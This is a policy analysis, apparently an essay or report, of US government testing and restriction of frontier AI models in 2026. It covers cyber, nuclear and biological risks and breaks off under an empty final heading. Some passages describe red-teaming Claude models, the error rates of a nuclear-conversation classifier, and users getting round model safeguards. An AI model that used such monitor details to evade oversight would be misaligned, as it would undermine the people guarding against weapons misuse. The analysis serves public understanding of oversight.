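Nine months later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Hospitals, banks and utilities can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their systems. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that attackers could use the same ability to freeze payment networks or shut hospitals down. Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos, and the White House began drafting an order on how the government should deal with such models.

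Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump said he disliked certain aspects of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review would become a de facto licensing system.

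The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft's section on frontier models is almost identical to the one in the order Trump signed on June 2. The main difference is that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allows up to 30. The draft also listed the director of NIST among the officials to be consulted, while the final order lists the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. Both versions disclaim any licensing requirement in the same words, so Trump answered the licensing worry by shortening the review. According to the Brennan Center, this change was enough for Sacks to drop his opposition.

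Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the 90-day version but conceded that a company that took part would ship later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to handle the queue that might build up, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had observed that companies recently released six models within three months. The shorter window eases both problems. It may also be long enough for a first round of tests, since in NSM-25 Biden gave the Energy Department 30 days to complete an initial nuclear evaluation once it had a model. Thirty days is much tighter if the aim is to repair the flaws that a model finds in other people's software before attackers get hold of the model.

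### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order gives the work jointly to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, and had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

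None of the three agencies (CISA, the Treasury and the NSA) is named as the overall lead, and some are better equipped than others. The Brennan Center notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, and that CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. It considers the Treasury familiar with threats to banks but not qualified to lead on AI risks across the government. The NSA has escaped the worst cuts, though it lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025. It is probably the only one of the three that could build a demanding test of cyberattack ability largely on its own.

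Their first task, in section 3(a), is to develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process that assesses AI models' advanced cyber abilities and sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes "maintain" to mean that officials will update the process as models improve. It contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, which uses public criteria to classify systems.

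The section then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Cooley and the Federation of American Scientists both read it as designating models, and the federation reads it as setting the standard as well. The order requires the director to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The three agencies must consult NIST while they build the process, but the director need not consult it when he makes the determination, because its parent department, Commerce, is not on this second list.

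The federation objects that if the NSA both writes and applies the standard, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, with the final decision left to government officials with security clearances. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money. But several already work for the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the department.

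Section 3(b) asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
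- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days for it.

Early access is meant to let potential targets, such as a company that runs a power grid, look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them before others can use the model. Trump also asks CISA in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the scheme on balance, warned that this lets officials choose who benefits, and that the organisations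 left out may be less prepared for new threats.

Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement, and the order sets no penalty for refusing to take part. It also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the government and the developer disagree about the results, so on its face the order allows the developer to go ahead.

The table shows how the assignments for cyber testing changed.

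| Question | NSM-25, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | EO 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | AISI for unclassified tests; NSA for classified ones | CAISI, with help from agencies expert in cyber risk | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly; NSA's director makes the determination |
| Commerce's role | Tester and main contact for developers | Leader | Consulted, through NIST |
| Deadline | February 21, 2025 for the NSA; April 22, 2025 for AISI | None | August 1, 2026 |
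| Threshold for special treatment | None | None | Classified |
| Access before release | Voluntary, length not stated | Not stated | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who sees the results | AISI, within 30 days; then the developer | Not stated | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |

### The restrictions of June 2026

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, described it as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) noted that the ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States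 as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic.

The ban applied to foreigners and took effect at once. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government publicly cited national security but gave little detail. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. In a statement quoted by the British radio station LBC, it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but users have found ways around the safeguards of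 many models, so a rule against any model with a known loophole would cover many models.

Commerce allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown began. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but that statement does not describe a test that another developer could prepare for.

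On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that the government had asked for a limited start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026).

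Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, while RANE described them as entities the government had vetted. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one.

Neither restriction resulted from the process in section 3, which was not due until August. Commerce, which has only a consulting role under that section, acted against Anthropic under its separate export-control powers. For OpenAI, the public record contains only a request. But the GPT-5.6 launch closely resembled the sequence in section 3(b), in which the government gets access first, then selected partners, then everyone else. Officials apparently improvised a version of the process before they had finished designing it.

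### The August framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also noted that Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. But the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

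The White House reviewed the framework with companies the next day, and some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither of the last two terms.
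- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded.
- During the government's 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to share models close to their final form instead of early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, since later training can change a model's abilities, but it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems.

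The leaked definition is broader than the one in the order, which covers only cyber abilities. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, for example. The phrase may just be a source's shorthand, but if it is accurate, the government has widened a cyber scheme without telling the public.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models, which is easier to explain as industrial policy than as security. In the Action Plan, the White House had called the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised a supportive environment for open models. But a model that can break into a hospital's computers is at least as dangerous when anyone can download it, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw it. Commerce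 could pressure Anthropic in June only because the company ran Fable on servers it controlled.

By September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. A smaller company building a strong closed model might not know whether the framework covered it.

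The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. It was apparently still unpublished in early December.

### Is it a licensing system?

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House described it as a way for companies to share their most advanced cyber models voluntarily and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). It argued that oversight on that scale would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the emphasis on voluntary sharing and called the order a step in the right direction, but he worried that it was vague. Both statements came ten days before the export controls on Anthropic, so neither is a reply to the criticism that followed.

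Critics from different political camps called the result licensing in practice. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Its sharpest complaint was that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

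The left-leaning Center for American Progress made a fuller case in August. It accepted that no single step created a licensing system but argued that the steps together did, because the government now influenced the standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. It saw the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It allowed that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate but objected to a president holding such power without published rules or a statute. It asked Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Adam Conner, the center's vice president for technology policy, wrote both this article and the October piece in Lawfare, so the two represent one author's view.

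The law supports part of each side's case. An article in Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence by executive order alone, because he would have needed an existing statute, which he did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only that section. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and that a model designated as covered would be a strong candidate for them. A company that submits a model for testing may therefore supply the evidence for restricting it. Not submitting a model isn't obviously safer, since Commerce acted against Anthropic without waiting for any result from the new process.

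"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of late June and early July 2026, at least for the two companies involved. OpenAI had a model ready and wanted to release it widely, but waited until the government was satisfied. The term fits Anthropic's case less well, because Anthropic released Fable without needing permission and lost the ability to offer it afterwards, which is closer to a recall. The claim that fear of similar treatment drove OpenAI's decision is plausible, because the two events were two weeks apart, but OpenAI presented its decision as part of continuing cooperation with the government. Whether the label has fitted since August depends on how officials have used the framework.

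Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an order, the government would keep getting access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. Trump signed the order a week later, but something very similar happened anyway. The framework did not yet exist in June, which partly excuses this. But outsiders cannot read the framework, so its existence is little evidence that the back channels have closed.

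### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read the order and see which officials are responsible. Outsiders can also see when a company releases a model and whether it reports having shared the model with the government first. They may learn of restrictions too, but mainly because companies disclose them. In June, for example, Anthropic announced its own shutdown and OpenAI explained its limited launch.

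An outsider cannot tell which models the NSA's director has designated, how many the agencies have tested, or whether a developer refused to take part. It is also hard to confirm that a working benchmark exists. The benchmark was due on August 1 along with the framework, but the official's statement, as Axios quoted it, mentioned only the framework. If a model proves useful to attackers after its release, the public will not know whether the NSA missed the danger, saw it and was ignored, or never had access to the model.

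CAISI's unclassified cyber results might have filled some of this gap. But days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

The test questions need to be kept from adversaries, and from developers who might train their models to do well on them, but that does not mean everything else must be secret. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but points out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to its product without learning how the government would study it.

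An equivalent for AI is harder to write. Biden's 2023 order set its threshold by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy concedes that this is a poor measure of danger, because more efficient methods let a smaller model do the same things, and further training after the main run can add abilities with little extra computation. The NSA's tests of what a model can do are better suited to the risk, but a developer cannot predict the result. De Mooy suggests using both, with a public computation threshold so that companies know when to expect a review, and secret tests to decide the outcome.

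Other disclosures would be simpler. The government could publish how many models it reviews each year and how long the reviews take, and give notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. It could also publish the criteria for trusted partners. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access in early August, chosen by unpublished standards. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would restore to Commerce a small part of the role it had in 2024.

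## Testing for nuclear and radiological risk: the Energy Department's role

In NSM-25, the 2024 national security memorandum, Biden divided cyber risk testing between Commerce and the NSA. He took nuclear risk away from Commerce and gave both the classified and unclassified tests to the Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA was already testing a commercial model by then, and it later helped build a tool that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The duty to test ended when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, and the public text of its replacement does not restore it.

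### Why Commerce did not get this job

The Energy Department has this role mainly because of a category of secret called restricted data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 uses this term for information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. Only people with the right clearance may handle restricted data. The Energy Department runs the system, and the scientists who design American nuclear weapons work at NNSA's laboratories.

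Without this access, testers may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for o1 that its testers had used no classified information or restricted data, which limited their ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. Based on what they could test, the company believed that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it said a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration" with the Energy Department. The American and British institutes' published tests of o1 did not cover nuclear risk.

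The Energy Department has also long held that restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out independently, whereas an official normally has to decide to classify other government information. On that view, a model that pieced together an accurate weapon design from public papers could create restricted data on a company's servers, and the company might not have anyone cleared to recognise it.

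It is less clear how much a model could add to the danger. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, argues that physical barriers and mature security arrangements substantially reduce the risks AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, which is not true of biology or cybersecurity. The forum still considers it essential to assess those risks. Its members have an interest in a reassuring answer, but the point about physical barriers is sound, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon from information alone. It is weaker for a government that already has the material and wants to shorten the design work, and for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

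AI developers have paid less attention to nuclear and radiological risk than to biological weapons. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, suggests that this may be due to a belief that progress requires extensive nuclear expertise and access to classified information. If so, the government has more reason to do the testing itself than in fields where outside researchers can do much of it.

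### What NSM-25 required

In section 3.3(f)(iii) of the 2024 memorandum, the White House gave the Energy Department 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to seek to develop "rapid systematic testing" of models' capacity to create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The department had to work closely with AISI and the NSA, which made sense because weapons scientists know which answers are dangerous but may not know how to elicit them from a language model.

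The department was to build and maintain facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data and secret information about threats. It also needed three kinds of tools:

- automated tests, which it had to update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could probe a model
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

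A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, so it will want to know who can copy them before it sends them to a government laboratory. Once a model has been exposed to restricted data, the laboratory may also be unable to return that copy. The memorandum asked for arrangements that covered companies' private models, government-built models, and open-weight models. NNSA could therefore test some models without asking a company for anything.

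By April 22, 2025, the department had to use the new capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and abilities, and their implications. It had to finish within 30 days of NNSA getting access to the model at an appropriate level of classification, so the 30-day period never began if a company didn't supply its model. Where appropriate, the department also had to test fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions, so that NNSA would not clear a model that became dangerous after a little extra training.

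The department also had to send the president an assessment by July 21, 2025, and at least once a year after that. The assessment had to summarise each evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend whether any problems found needed correcting, and judge whether the test methods were good enough. The recommendation could cover steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of restricted data, which would be relevant if a model itself produced such data. The department could only recommend corrections, and the assessment went to the president, not to the public.

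### The Action Plan's broader category

The Action Plan includes nuclear risk among the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) risks that CAISI should evaluate with help from expert agencies, but has no separate entry for it. The recommendation does not name the Energy Department, though it is an obvious candidate to help. The plan does name the department among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers so that the government can keep offering "cutting-edge evaluations". It sets no date for a first test for nuclear risk and does not call for yearly assessments.

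One argument for the broader category is that the same model may need testing for every kind of weapon. But putting CAISI in the lead does not clear its staff to see restricted data. CAISI could arrange access to a model and bring the results together, while NNSA would still have to write the most sensitive questions and judge the answers. Under NSM-25, the Energy Department was responsible if a test was not done. Under the plan, both agencies could reasonably deny responsibility, CAISI because it had no nuclear specialists and Energy because it had not been asked to lead.

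### What NNSA has done

In April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to make sure the model did not give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the work that November. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

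The work continued for about a year and covered more than one Claude model. The partners then moved from studying the risk to monitoring for it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* described a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company had developed it with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories.

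NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations, so NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and generated artificial test conversations from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

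The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. It labelled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

These are good results for a first version, but the absence of false alarms is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the little over 300 test conversations were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could quite easily get all 80 right. Harmful conversations are also much rarer in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If one such conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of only 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real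 case.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the prompts were not written for the classifier, though Anthropic did not report how many there were.

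These figures measure how well a separate system recognises suspicious conversations, not how dangerous Claude is. NNSA's findings about what the models could contribute to a weapon remain unpublished. The table compares the public record with the duties in NSM-25.

| Duty | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to develop a testing capability | February 21, 2025 | Good for expert probing, which NNSA had been doing since April 2024 |
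| Create and update automated tests of models | No separate date | None known; the classifier sorts conversations and does not test a model's knowledge |
| Complete first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model | April 22, 2025 | A year of red-teaming makes a completed evaluation likely, but there are no dates with which to check the 30 days |
| Test modified models where appropriate | April 22, 2025 | None known |
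| Send the president an assessment | July 21, 2025, then yearly | None known, though the department could have complied in secret |

### Other developers, and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. There is little public evidence that any of them did. In its remark about o1, OpenAI said it needed the Energy Department's help but did not describe any work under way.

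NNSA might also gain access to other companies' models through CAISI's testing agreements. But DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in 2026 that CAISI's interagency TRAINS Taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use. The article also described CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other systems. The comparison covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, so it would not show whether any of the models could help with a nuclear weapon.

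NNSA's one well-documented partnership, with Anthropic, became uncertain in early 2026. On February 27, the president told agencies to stop using the company's products after a dispute over military use, PBS reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that agencies had six months to phase them out. An NNSA spokesperson told her that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

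There appears to be no public account of how that review ended. Officials could have treated testing a model for danger separately from relying on it for government work. Commerce evidently did, since NIST announced in May that it had renegotiated its earlier testing partnerships, including one with Anthropic. But a broad reading of the president's order would have stopped NNSA from running Claude for any purpose. That would have cut the government's nuclear experts off from one of the most capable families of models because of an unrelated dispute.

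### After the rescission

The memorandum that replaced NSM-25, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, is addressed to the Secretary of Energy among others and gives the department several jobs:

- helping to plan computing facilities for national security work, including a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money
- forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology, by October 3, 2026
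- developing ways to apply AI to national security missions
- setting up shared exchanges of data and models with the military and intelligence agencies
- helping with a joint strategy for managing AI risks and securing the government's most critical systems.

The partnerships come closest to the old duty, because they may include joint red-teaming exercises. Their stated purpose is to secure American AI, including against people who try to copy a model by training another on its answers. A company and NNSA could use the same exercises to look for nuclear risks, but the text does not require it. The test range is for "national security use cases", so it seems meant for checking whether AI works for the government's purposes. The classified annex that Trump promised might contain a nuclear testing duty, though nothing in the public text suggests one.

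Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 tells agencies to end certain contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The Energy Department could seek such an exception to keep testing a company's models under an affected contract.

The department's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to speed up research rather than test models for nuclear and radiological risk. Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, told the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models. The first yearly report to the president, due on November 24, 2026, must cover the platform's abilities, users, scientific results and partnerships, but need not cover the dangers of commercial models. Anthropic's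 *Genesis Mission partnership* likewise describes work on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity.

Under the Genesis order, the Secretary must apply classification requirements to the platform and set procedures for vetting its users. These security rules matter because the department will train its own scientific models, some of which may learn from sensitive data. But controlling access does not show what a model can do, and the order has no equivalent to NSM-25's call for arrangements to bring government-built models into NNSA's testing facilities.

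NNSA's part in the mission also emphasises using AI. On June 24, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it had developed using AI and 3D printing. Six days later, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret restricted data. It was the first cloud authorised to do so across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, and it will host NNSA's first Genesis projects. Such a system could also help with classified tests of AI models, although the announcement lists only uses such as engineering, simulation and data analysis.

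NNSA can still test models, although it no longer has a duty to. It was red-teaming Claude before NSM-25 existed, and NSPM-11 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Atomic Energy Act also still restricts who may see the relevant secrets, so the practical argument for involving NNSA is as strong as it was in 2024. But the Act's rules on restricted data do not set a date for testing a model, and NNSA could stop testing without violating any instruction in the public text of NSPM-11 or the Genesis order.

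*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a broader role for the department's laboratories. They would work with NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies on a common scale of AI hazards, modelled partly on how the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by danger. The agencies would publish the scale within six months, and each level would require its own safeguards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that developers had those safeguards in place.

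## Testing for biological and chemical weapons risk

In the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, Biden put the Energy Department in charge of nuclear tests and the NSA in charge of classified cyber tests, but he put nobody in charge of classified tests for biological and chemical weapons risk. Three agencies had to plan those tests together, and none of them had to run one by a set date. The 2025 Action Plan made CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the lead for evaluating biological and chemical risks as well as nuclear and cyber ones. That is simpler, but the plan sets no deadlines and does not require any other agency to help.

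### Why there was no obvious lead

The Energy Department lawfully employs people to design nuclear weapons. No American agency has a similar staff for biological weapons, because the United States gave up its programme in 1969 and later joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The relevant knowledge is spread among health scientists who understand pathogens, military laboratories that study how to protect troops from them, and intelligence analysts who follow the groups that might want them. AISI, as Commerce's centre was then named, knew how to test language models.

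There are also fewer physical barriers to making biological weapons than nuclear ones. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of AI and biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), points out that biology has no clear equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant. Many dangerous agents occur in nature, and the equipment for working with them has widespread legitimate uses. A model that supplies missing knowledge could therefore increase the danger from biological weapons more than the danger from nuclear weapons.

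### What NSM-25 assigned

Section 3.3(g)(i) first directs "the United States Government" as a whole to advance classified evaluations of how far AI models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats, then assigns parts of the work to particular agencies. The table lists these duties alongside AISI's unclassified work and the Action Plan's recommendations.

| Job | NSM-25 | Action Plan |
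|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests and guidance for developers | AISI, by April 22, 2025 | CAISI leads evaluations; no guidance for developers on these weapons |
| Plan for classified tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI jointly, by May 22, 2025 | None |
| Threat expertise | Homeland Security, continuously | Unnamed agencies with expertise in CBRNE weapons |
| Facilities for classified tests | Energy pilot project, by July 21, 2025 | None |
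| Keeping tests up to date | One of the subjects for the joint plan | CAISI, with national security agencies and research institutions |

The schedule was slower than for cyber tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop a working capability for cyber tests, while the three agencies had 210 days to produce a roadmap for biological and chemical ones. The Energy Department's pilot had to offer expertise and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests", but the department did not have to conduct any. It had to give the president a yearly assessment of nuclear risk, but not of biological or chemical risk.

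The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had no named part in the classified work, although Biden addressed the memorandum to its secretary. The three planners had to consult the Defense Department and "other relevant agencies," so HHS could join only as one of those others.

Homeland Security had the most continuous role. It had to help judge whether proposed tests were feasible, interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks. The results needed interpretation because a test score alone does not show how much a model adds to the threat. A model's ability to explain a laboratory step well is alarming if that step has stopped would-be attackers in the past, and less so otherwise. AISI's staff could measure the quality of the explanation, but they would need threat information from others to know whether the step had stopped attackers.

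### Tests that resemble weapons work

The White House asked the three agencies to work out how to keep others from mistaking the tests or simulations for offensive weapons development. Written examinations are unlikely to cause that problem, but they leave open the main question about biological risk, which is whether good advice is enough for someone without laboratory experience.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider hands-on skill the critical remaining barrier. They think AI does not yet substitute for it, though they expect the barrier to shrink. The two findings are compatible because the test measured advice, not what a beginner could do with it.

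The most direct test would be to watch people follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. If a government did this in secret with dangerous material, other states could reasonably suspect a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, has no inspectors who could confirm that the work was defensive. A rival might then use the suspicion to justify a programme of its own. Plausible precautions include using harmless substitutes, having lawyers review each test against the treaties, and telling allies about the work. The memorandum left the choice to the roadmap.

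### Results that are themselves sensitive

The roadmap also had to cover safeguards for tests involving sensitive or classified information. Biology has no counterpart to the Energy Department's restricted data, and much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers. A set of test questions and answers could contain only public facts and still be sensitive, because an expert had picked out the ones that matter. The results can be sensitive too, since a report that one model helps with a particular step while its competitors do not would show an attacker which model to use.

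The developer still needs enough detail to fix the problem, and its staff may have no security clearance. According to FedScoop, a Homeland Security report on AI and these weapons proposed training model evaluators and red teams on the threats, including specific high-risk materials, if they passed background checks or obtained clearances. That would help a developer's own testers ask better questions, but the company would still have to decide how much its cleared staff could tell the engineers who train the model.

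### What became of Homeland Security's role

Homeland Security's specialists in this field worked mainly in its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024), the department's testimony to Congress, traces the office to a 2018 statute and describes its job as protecting the country from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The office no longer exists. In the spending law for fiscal year 2026, Congress accepted the administration's proposal to dismantle it and move its functions elsewhere in the department. Drawing on the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, the political news service Legis1 called this the one major concession the administration won from Congress in that law. Coyle reported in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) that a civil service coordinator now oversees the dispersed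 work in place of an assistant secretary. Coyle thought some of the moves made sense, such as giving radiation detection equipment to the border agency and training to the emergency management agency, but expected the subject to lose influence within the department. Neither of those two transfers would obviously help anyone interpret tests of AI models.

NSM-25 gave the duty to the department rather than to this office, so other Homeland Security scientists could have continued the work. But Trump rescinded the memorandum on June 5, 2026, less than three weeks after Coyle's post, and that ended the duty. The public text of NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, does not assign biological or chemical testing to anyone, though the classified annex might. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Homeland Security but not to the Secretary of HHS.

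The department's role had already become uncertain with the Action Plan, which does not name it in any recommendation on evaluating these risks. The plan also omits it from the list of agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers, which includes Commerce, Energy, Defense and the intelligence community.

### Keeping the tests current

The White House's Action Plan recommends that CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions "build, maintain, and update as necessary" the government's national security tests. The recommendation appears in identical words in the sections on frontier models and biosecurity.

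Regular updating is important in biology because the public tests have quickly become outdated. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the publicly described benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. These included benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI added that it was hard to say what high scores implied about real danger, and that many other biological evaluations were too opaque for outsiders to know what they measured.

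The mention of research institutions improves on NSM-25, which did not name them as partners in the classified work, because some of the most demanding biological tests come from outside government. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the nonprofit, which tests AI models for biological risk, briefed CAISI staff working on biology-related standards. CAISI therefore had people working on the subject in the year it was renamed.

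### The record so far

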